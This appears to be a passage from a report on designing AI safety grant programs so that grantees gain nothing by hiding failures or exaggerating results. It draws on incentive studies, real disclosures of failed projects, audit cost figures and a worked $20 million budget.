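Protection from penalties suits misstatements better than failed projects. A funder could promise not to penalize a group that corrects an inflated count of briefings within, say, 30 days of discovering it, provided the error was honest. It can't promise in the same way to overlook a failed project, because renewing one group's grant leaves less money for the rest, whereas letting one pilot keep a license takes nothing from other pilots.

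### Tolerance now, rewards later

Forgiving failure could also change which projects groups choose. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who can repeat a familiar method, try a new one or do nothing. The familiar method has a known chance of success. The new one is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, the worker learns that it is better.

Suppose the group of ten has two grant periods. Safe questions produce a good result half the time. The hard problem has a 50% chance of being solvable. If it is, each period of work on it succeeds 80% of the time, and if not, work on it never succeeds. A first attempt therefore has a 40% chance of success, but one success proves that the problem is solvable. After a failure, the group goes back to safe questions.

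The table shows how many rewards the group can expect under different terms, if each rewarded success pays the same:

| Terms | Safe questions | Hard problem first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward success in both periods | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| The same, but end the grant after a first failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Reward success only in the second period | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The hard problem is slightly better for the funder, but the threat of termination gives the group a reason to choose the safe questions. Rewarding only later success makes the hard problem clearly better for the group. It also discourages idling, because a group that did nothing in the first period would have a 50% chance of success in the second, compared with 62% for a group that had explored.

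Manso proves that the cheapest contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for early success, since that would favor the familiar method. It pays for later success, and sometimes for early failure too. Paying for early failure makes sense when it is stronger evidence of exploration than succeeding twice. In the example, a group that tries the hard problem is 1.2 times as likely to fail at first as one that uses the familiar method, but 1.28 times as likely to succeed twice. The funder should therefore tolerate early failure but pay only for two successes.

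Paying only for failure would be a mistake because a group that does nothing fails most often, so the contract also needs the later reward.

The funder must also be able to commit to long-term support. Manso shows that a series of short contracts makes exploration more expensive to encourage, and sometimes impossible. A funder may intend to be patient but find another group more promising at renewal. A written promise of a second grant period would be more convincing than a reputation for patience.

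In the model, everyone can see whether the work succeeded, so nobody can hide a failure. The model therefore addresses effort shifting, while the disclosure calculation covers misreporting. A funder that forgives early failure helps with both problems.

### The lemonade stand experiment

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price, color and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district. The school was the most profitable location, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so participants who moved there usually did worse at first.

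The researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of earning money:

| Terms | Tried other locations in rounds 1–10 | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten rounds if profits are low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a $2.50 payment if the game ends early | 59% | 65% |

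The first column is the share of choices, and the second is the share of people. The first three groups had about 50 people each, and the last two had 71 and 78.

People on a fixed wage were free to explore but took less care. Only 55% kept proper records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of people whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. This supports the view that a grant should tolerate early failure but still reward later results.

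The experiment in the last row seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a wind-down grant. Among people whose games did not end early, the small payment raised the share who found the best location from 45% to 65%. With everyone included, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). The evidence that the payment led people to try more locations is somewhat better, since it covers everyone (p = 0.05).

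In a second experiment, 30 people chose between a mountain with a known chance of gold and one that might be rich or empty. When the unknown mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 people tried it first if they were paid only for the second period, compared with 9 if they were paid for both. When the chance was 5%, paying only for the second period lowered the employer's expected profit from about 76 to 59. Rewarding only later results is therefore a poor policy for ideas that are very unlikely to succeed, and a funder still has to judge which ideas those are.

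The participants earned about $24 for an hour's work and couldn't lie about their results. The experiment didn't test whether a safety net would make them more honest.

### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for the same effect among working scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds biologists for about five years at a time, lets them change projects freely, and keeps paying for two years if it drops them. At renewal it asks for only their five best papers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically makes grants of three to five years for specific projects and, according to the paper, is much less forgiving of failure.

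The Hughes institute's first review was more lenient than its second. The institute dropped 15.5% of investigators after their first term and 28% of the rest after their second. Achievements during the preceding term predicted who survived the second review but not the first. The institute's tolerance had limits, since about 61% of investigators would survive both reviews at those rates.

The study compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants, giving more weight to those who most resembled the Hughes investigators before their appointment. Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected, and 97% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also had more flops, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. The difference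 in output appeared only after four or five years, which is longer than most AI safety grants last.

The Hughes investigators had more hits and more flops, as one would expect if they had taken bigger risks. This pattern is harder to explain if the institute had simply picked the best people, but its judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new. Hughes investigators also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than the others. The institute provided freedom, feedback, long terms and a two-year safety net all at once, so nobody can say how much the safety net contributed.

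### What followed real disclosures

Some direct evidence comes from Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, which runs a small grants program covering many causes, including AI safety. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* contains grantees' accounts of 73 projects, mostly in their own words, with Alexander's comments. The two rounds cost about $3 million, or about $41,000 per project.

Several grantees admitted failure plainly:

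- A neuroscience researcher found his project harder than expected, moved on to something else and returned the money. Alexander wrote, "I appreciate his honesty."
- A researcher who wanted to change how the World Health Organization picks flu strains for vaccines attended its meetings and concluded that the plan wasn't feasible. He now works under Good Ancestors, another of Alexander's grantees.
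- Someone who had hoped to buy farmland for the people working it couldn't find a suitable plot, and plans to continue.
- A grantee's plan to teach forecasting to EU officials didn't work out, but the same person now runs such workshops with a think tank.

None of the grantees who reported failure seems to have suffered for it, but the grants were small and mostly one-off, so they had little renewal funding to lose. At least 17 of the 73 projects sent no update. Some of these were visibly thriving, such as a group whose proposals on science funding had influenced Congress, while Alexander could find no trace of two others. Many people told him his request for an update had gone to their spam folders, so silence isn't a sign of failure. A funder that wants to distinguish failed projects from missed emails could make the last payment depend on sending a report, whatever the report says.

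Larger organizations have also disclosed failures. In December 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told supporters that the research program it had started in 2017 had largely failed and that its leaders were looking for alternatives. It had kept most of that research private, so outsiders had almost no chance of finding out. By the formula, this is when a grantee loses the most by being candid. Five months later, the institute announced the largest donation in its history, about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor, and another $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The gifts show that the admission didn't drive all donors away, but not that donors rewarded it, because cryptocurrency prices were soaring at the time.

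In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a popular method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. A much simpler technique was better at detecting harmful requests, and the team said it would put less work into sparse autoencoders. The team has kept publishing since, but its members work for a large company, and no outside grant depended on the result. The disclosure probably helped funders and other researchers more than it hurt the team, because many groups were working on the same method.

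The charity Evidence Action ran No Lean Season, a program that lent poor laborers in rural Bangladesh money to travel for work in the months before the harvest. Early trials were promising, and GiveWell named the program a top charity in 2017. A larger trial then found that the loans hadn't increased migration or income. Evidence Action stopped seeking money for the program in 2018 and closed it in 2019, citing both the trial results and financial misconduct at a local partner. GiveWell kept supporting the charity's other work, and in 2022 recommended up to $64.7 million for Evidence Action's water-treatment program.

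That is a good outcome for a candid organization, but Evidence Action had other programs, while the group of ten would be closing its only one. All three organizations survived, and groups that had to close because of their disclosures are harder to find.

### Gaming candor

Once funders reward admissions of failure, grantees can learn to produce them. The easiest way is to fail at something trivial. For example, a group could test an idea that nobody believed in and claim the reward when it didn't work.

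A funder can tie the premium to how surprising the failure is. Suppose it pays $200,000 multiplied by an outsider's estimate of the probability of success, recorded before the work began. A group would receive $6,000 for the failure of an idea with a 3% chance and $70,000 for the failure of the detector, which had a 35% chance. But a group that knows more than the outsider can still cheat. If the outsider gives an idea a 60% chance and the group privately knows it has 5%, the group can expect $114,000. That would pay one researcher for nearly seven months, so the group would profit from staging a test that takes less work. The premium should therefore be lower than the cost of running the test. It can reimburse the work of writing up a failure but shouldn't pay for the failure itself.

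A group can also present an unimportant failure as an important one. Staff at a replication project that Alexander funded call the equivalent in psychology "Importance Hacking", where a worthless result is presented so that reviewers think it matters, and they now find it more often than p-hacking. An outsider who only checks that a negative result is true won't catch this kind of exaggeration, so the funder should also ask a researcher who uses the method whether the result would change their plans.

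Grantees can also use candor to win funding. Admitting a small fault makes the rest of an application more believable, and a moving account of lessons learned may win over a grantmaker who values honesty. Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that applicants who wrote well usually turned out to be good bets, though he calls this conclusion self-serving. He also wonders whether lobbying groups seemed so successful partly because lobbyists are good at sounding successful. The same skill would help them sound candid. A funder can rely less on the prose by asking what the group predicted, what happened and how much it spent.

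A grantee who changes direction has an incentive to propose whatever the funder favors. Alexander writes that his program "(almost) always approves of pivoting to AI safety research". Some of those pivots may have been good, but because he says this openly, a grantee whose project is failing knows what kind of project to propose next. A funder could ask whether it would have funded the new plan if a stranger had submitted it.

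The offer to reward an admission of failure should expire before the funder draws the third of grants it will audit, as the pilots' offer of immunity expires after ten days. Suppose admitting a failure is worth 60% of a renewal and hiding it is worth 56%. If a group can wait for the draw, it can admit the failure only if its own grant is chosen. It then has a two-thirds chance of getting 70% and a one-third chance of getting 60%, which averages about 67%, so every group would wait.

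The reward also has an upper limit. If admitting failure brings a 60% chance of renewal and truthfully reporting modest success brings only 50%, groups with modest success will start describing their work as failure. No reward works in this case, because it has to be above 56% for failed groups to admit failure and below 50% for modestly successful groups to report truthfully. The funder has to catch more hidden failures first. If it caught 40% of them, hiding a failure would bring a 42% chance of renewal, and a reward of 45% would suit both groups.

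### Does this pay for bad work?

Rewarding groups that admit failure need not leave less money for groups that succeed, because a funder that can't detect failures already pays for them. Suppose 20 groups fail and all of them hide it. The funder renews 56% of them on average, which costs $44.8 million. If it instead offers nine-month wind-down grants and all 20 admit failure, it renews six for $24 million and pays the other 14 a total of $21 million. The total of $45 million is almost the same because the offer only has to match what a group could expect to gain by hiding its failure. The funder also learns which groups failed and can renew the six with the best new plans.

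The comparison is less favorable if many groups would have been honest anyway. If ten of the 20 would have admitted failure without a wind-down grant, the old policy costs $34.4 million, so the offer costs $10.6 million more and leads ten more groups to report failure. Whether those reports are worth the money depends on how often groups hide failure, which nobody has measured. A funder that believes its grantees are mostly honest should prefer cheaper offers, such as letting groups keep unspent money for an approved new plan.

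The objection is stronger when a group failed because it did poor work. A funder can limit its offers to groups that ran their registered test and kept their records, whatever the result. This excludes a group that did nothing, but not one that worked hard and still did poor work.

Repeated failure is weaker evidence of poor work than it seems. If an honest attempt at a hard problem has a 35% chance of success, 42% of good groups will fail twice in a row. A rule that forgave only one failure every five years, like the aviation rule, would drive many of them back to easy questions. The funder could instead apply that limit to misstatements and review the research more strictly the second time, as the Hughes institute does.

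Generous terms may also attract weak groups. The lemonade stand experiment didn't test this, because participants didn't choose their terms. Ederer and Manso leave open how to attract creative people while keeping out those who want an easy income. For an AI safety funder, the safest course is probably to offer these terms only to groups it has already decided to fund, and to keep the same standard for first grants.

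## Combining the defenses within a budget

No single defense protects against every form of gaming, so a funder will want to use several. But each takes money and staff time, and some interfere with each other.

### Which defenses help each other

| Pair | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and rewards for candor | Help | The more hidden failures auditors find, the less a funder has to offer for an admission |
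| Audits and recorded plans | Help | An auditor can compare the results with a dated plan, which exposes effort shifting |
| Audits and unpredictability | Help | A lottery can pick the grants and the claims to check |
| Audits and several measures | Conflict | Every extra measure gives the auditor more to verify |
| Recorded plans and rewards for candor | Help | A dated prediction shows that a group attempted something hard before it failed |
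| Recorded plans and unpredictability | Depends | A group can't plan for secret criteria, but a lottery can choose which recorded steps to check |
| Recorded plans and several measures | Conflict | Each measure needs its own prediction and resolution criteria |
| Several measures and unpredictability | Help | Drawing two measures from a published pool saves the cost of collecting the rest |
| Several measures and rewards for candor | Depends | Under the lowest-score rule, one admitted failure can cost a group its grant, while an average is more forgiving |
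| Unpredictability and rewards for candor | Conflict | A group that can't tell how a funder will treat a failure has a reason to hide it |

Most of the conflicts come from secrecy or from long lists of measures, and drawing measures at random from a published pool reduces both problems. If an auditor needs half a day to verify each measure, verifying eight would take four days per grant, while verifying two drawn at random would take one.

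Secret criteria undermine recorded plans the most, because the funder and the group need to agree beforehand on what would count as success. The former head of an AI policy nonprofit has complained that he never learned how many bill edits, press mentions or meetings his donors expected for $2 million. He thinks that if he had known in 2023, there is a good chance he would have turned the money down as too little for those results, or he might have refocused the work. Either would have been better for the donors than finding out two years later.

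### A simulated regulator

Only one study seems to have tested several of these defenses together. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated firms and a regulator to see what happens when a legal limit becomes precise enough for software to read.

Each simulated market has 80 firms. In every period, a firm chooses one of seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The firms learn by trial and error which strategies pay, and they copy profitable competitors. The model ran 30 times under each of five kinds of regulation. Each run lasted 240 periods, and the results come from the last 30% of each run.

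The most elaborate regime adds a *random margin* and an *outcome guardrail* to a precise rule that the regulator updates. The random margin makes audits less predictable. The outcome guardrail lets the regulator step in when a delayed and unreliable signal suggests that a firm is causing harm, even if the firm is within the limit. The expected number of audits stays the same, so any advantage of this regime doesn't come from more auditing.

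| Regime | Firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never updated | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise rule, never updated | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise rule, updated when harm rises | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise rule, regulator learns by trial and error | 38.2% | 0.183 |
| Precise rule with both defenses | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Updating the rule reduced harm a little but didn't stop firms from crowding up to the limit. The bundle reduced both harm and crowding more. A separate set of 12 runs removed its parts one at a time. Harm was 0.177 with both defenses, 0.179 without the random margin and 0.197 without the guardrail, so nearly all of the reduction in harm came from the guardrail, which checks outcomes. More audits didn't replace it, since harm was 0.196 when the chance of an audit rose from 12% to 16% with neither defense in place.

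The vague rule did as well as the bundle, so in this model the two defenses did little more than undo the damage from making the rule precise. This result is a poor argument for secret criteria, because the simulation leaves out honest newcomers who would lose out by guessing the rule wrong. The paper recommends randomizing which firms the regulator inspects and keeping the rules public.

The fixed budget also doesn't cover the work of handling extra interventions. The regulator intervened in 9.8% of cases under the bundle, compared with 4.1% under the precise fixed rule.

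The simulation shows that the argument for combining defenses is coherent, but not how large the benefit would be for grantees, because He chose the cost and harm of each strategy instead of estimating them from real firms. The simulated firms care only about profit, while most AI safety grantees care about the goal as well. The simulated firms also have 240 periods to learn, which would take 480 years if each period were a two-year grant.

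The most effective part of the bundle is also the hardest for an AI safety funder to copy. He notes that the guardrail works best when harmful conduct is visible, but a funder can't see how much risk a grant removed. It can come closest to seeing this when an outsider tests the group's work directly, as in the sealed test of the detector for concealed intentions. Policy work has no such test, so the funder has to rely on an auditor's judgment.

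### What funders spend on checking

Foundations spend little on finding out what their grants achieved. The Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Benchmarking Foundation Evaluation Practices 2020* (2020) surveyed 161 foundations in 2019. The typical foundation had one evaluator for almost 16 program staff, compared with one for every ten in 2015. More than half spent under $200,000 a year on outside evaluators, and almost two-thirds included evaluation money in fewer than a tenth of their grants.

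Evaluation spending as a share of grants is a better guide for a program of a given size. The Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation Quality and Spending Analysis 2018* (2018) reports that its evaluation spending rose from 0.7% of grants in 2013 to 1.3% in 2016, short of its 2% goal. On $20 million in grants, those shares would be $140,000, $260,000 and $400,000.

These figures are rough. The Center for Effective Philanthropy found median spending of $200,000 a year, but only 35% of the foundations that answered were quite or extremely confident in their own number.

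Grantees also bear some of the cost, which doesn't appear in the funder's accounts. According to Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *Learning and Evaluation* (2025), 80% of grantmakers at least sometimes require grantees to evaluate their own work, and 38% of those give no extra money for it.

Choosing grants costs more than checking them. Lightcone Commons charges 5% on top of the grants, 2% for the evaluators and 3% for the platform, with lower rates for large funders. At the full rate, the fee on a $20 million round would be $1 million. It pays for recommendations, due diligence, contracts and payments, so audits would be extra. According to *Lightcone Commons*, a donor who chooses grants directly can expect to spend about 50 hours, while one who relies on the evaluators needs about ten hours to decide which of them to trust.

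Figures for staff hours per grant are harder to find. One former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving guessed that he spent a third of his time on things other than grants. At that rate, a grantmaker who works 1,800 hours a year and awards $30 million in grants of $500,000 would have about 20 hours per grant, including the time spent on applications that fail.

Panels have far less time per application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round, and in 2026 they faced more than 200 applications, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Spread evenly, that is less than nine minutes per application.

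Applicants spend less time on applications than evaluators might expect. Staff at one fund in the effective altruism movement estimated that an application takes one to four hours, and told applicants with a well-developed plan that 30 to 60 minutes should be enough.

### Applications written by AI

In 2026, an applicant could do much of that work in minutes with AI. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), a researcher gave an AI writing tool the criteria for an Australian grant, a guide to good applications, and the title and aim of one of their own failed proposals. After about 20 more prompts, the tool had produced a draft clearer and more confident than the human version. The researcher thought it could win funding with some polishing, though no panel scored it.

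Funders are already receiving more applications. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 research funders in six countries rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for one British fellowship to 142% for a European one. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who collected the figures, think AI is a likely cause, but they caution in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* that nobody can yet pinpoint its effect on volume or quality. None of the 12 is described as an AI safety funder, though Mowshowitz reports a "huge torrent" of applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

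Rees told Times Higher Education that the marginal cost of producing an application "falls to zero". This weakens every defense that relies on reading applications. A tool that can write a fluent proposal can also write a fluent theory of change and a convincing account of failure, so it raises scores on all the written measures at once. It can't make a congressional office confirm a briefing that never took place, or get a bad detector through a sealed test. A funder should therefore move some of its effort from reading applications to checking results.

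Bans on AI-written applications are unlikely to help, since RoRI's researchers doubt that funders could enforce them. Lightcone Commons labels each application with a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. But an honest researcher may use AI to write up a good idea, so a high score is a poor reason to reject an application.

Panels may rely more on an applicant's track record instead. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) warn that past funding then becomes a reason to fund the same people again. They cite a Dutch study of early-career researchers with nearly identical review scores. Over the next eight years, those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly lost. In a field as small as AI safety, a funder that relies on track records should reserve some small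 grants for people who don't have one.

### A $20 million program

This example uses an invented program that makes 40 two-year grants worth $20 million in total. The funder wants to know how much checking to buy. The table lists the assumed numbers, and the rest of the design follows from them by arithmetic.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Grants | 20 of $100,000, 5 of $200,000, 10 of $500,000 and 5 of $2.4 million |
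| Applications | 200, each needing three hours of staff time |
| Cost of a day | $2,000 for an auditor or other outsider, $1,000 for the funder's or a grantee's staff |
| Quick check | 3 auditor days, 1 staff day and 1 grantee day; catches 30% of misstatements |
| Full audit | 16 auditor days, 3 staff days and 5 grantee days; catches 60% of misstatements and hidden failures |
| Short recorded plan | 2 grantee days and 1 staff day |
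| Full recorded plan | 10 grantee days and 2 days for an outsider who settles the predictions |
| Penalty for a misstatement | Five times what the group could gain from it |
| Chance of renewal after a failure | 70% if the group hides it and nobody finds out, 30% if the group admits it |
| Waste from exaggeration | 5% of the money in grants that nobody checks |

The 5% would be right if, for example, one group in ten won a renewal by exaggerating and half of that money did no good. Nobody has measured the real figure.

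A quick check costs $8,000 and a full audit $40,000, counting everybody's time. The funder uses them as follows:

| Grant size | Recorded plan | Check | Cost | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | The application itself | None, but the last payment waits for a final report | Negligible | About 0% |
| $200,000 and $500,000 | Short | Quick checks on 11 of 15, chosen by lottery | $133,000 | 2.2% |
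| $2.4 million | Full | Full audit of all five | $270,000 | 2.3% |
| All 40 grants | | 11 quick checks and 5 full audits | $403,000 | 2.0% |

The application for small grants has four questions, like the one for Lightcone Commons. The funder picks a few favorites and draws lots among the other proposals that meet a simple standard. A group that wants more money applies again on the same terms as everyone else, so it gains little by exaggerating its results.

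Each group with a grant of $200,000 or $500,000 records a one-page plan with dated predictions. The funder publishes eight measures and draws two by lottery when the work ends. It also draws the 11 groups for quick checks, in which the auditor verifies the two measures and a few claims from the final report. Eleven is the smallest number that meets the deterrence condition, since 11/15 × 30% is 22% and the condition requires more than 20%.

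The five largest grants get a full chain of predictions and an audit that compares the results with those predictions. Quick checks would discourage exaggeration here too, but a group whose whole project has failed has more to hide. If the funder gave all five only a quick check, a group that hid a failure would still have a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of renewal, compared with 30% for admitting it. A full audit cuts the chance to 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%, so admitting failure becomes the better choice without any extra reward. The offer to consider renewing a group that admits failure has to expire before its audit starts.

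The funder could instead keep the quick checks and pay groups to admit failures. By the disclosure calculation, it would have to promise about six and a half months of wind-down money, or $650,000, to each group that admitted a failure and lost its grant. Fully auditing all five groups costs $160,000 more than quickly checking them, so the audits are much cheaper if even one group fails and isn't renewed.

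Of the $403,000, $246,000 goes to auditors and other outsiders. The rest pays for 41 days of the funder's staff time and 116 days of the grantees' time. The funder should add the cost of the grantees' time to their grants. If choosing the grants takes 20 hours each, or 100 days altogether, the plans and checks add about 40% to the staff's workload.

A rise in applications could add as much again. If they grew by 57%, as they did at the research funders between 2022 and 2025, the program would receive 314 instead of 200. Reading the extra 114 would take 342 hours, or about 43 working days. The funder could save most of that time by rejecting hopeless applications in a few minutes each and using the lottery for the rest of the small grants.

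### Which grants are worth checking

The plans and quick checks for the 15 middle grants cost an average of about $8,900 per grant and save 5% of the grant money, so they pay for themselves only on grants larger than about $177,000. On a $100,000 grant they would cost $8,900 to save $5,000, while on a $500,000 grant they would save $25,000.

The threshold depends mainly on the assumption that exaggeration wastes 5% of the money. At 2%, the threshold rises to about $443,000, and at 10% it falls to about $89,000. A funder could learn which figure is closer by checking 20 small grants once, accepting the loss on those checks, and counting the misstatements.

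Many AI safety grants are too small for checks like these. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and describes itself as fast and tolerant of failure. A fund like that is probably better off spending more on choosing people than auditing them. A group that receives several small grants from the same funder should count as one large grantee, so that it can't stay below the threshold by splitting its requests.

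### If audits cost twice as much

Good auditors could easily cost more than $2,000 a day. If the seven evaluators named at the launch of Lightcone Commons directed all of a $20 million round and worked 50 hours each, their 2% fee would come to more than $1,100 an hour. Many will earn less per hour because they work much longer, and some funders pay lower fees, but people who can judge alignment research have other ways to earn money.

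Suppose every check costs twice as much, so a quick check costs $16,000 and a full audit $80,000. The threshold for the middle grants rises to about $295,000, which makes the five $200,000 grants too small to check, so the funder treats them like the $100,000 ones. It runs quick checks on seven of the ten $500,000 grants, which is again just enough to deter exaggeration.

It should still fully audit the five largest. The whole design then costs $612,000, or 3.1% of the money.

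A funder that refuses to spend more than about 2% would have to cut the full audits to two, chosen by lottery, and give the other three large grants a quick check. That lowers the total to $420,000. But the chance of finding a hidden failure falls to 42%, so hiding one becomes worth 41% of a renewal, while admitting it is worth only 30%. To make admitting a failure worth as much as hiding it, the funder would have to offer almost four months of wind-down money, at an average cost of $254,000 for each large group that failed. Cutting the audits saves $192,000, so one failure among the five would use up the saving.
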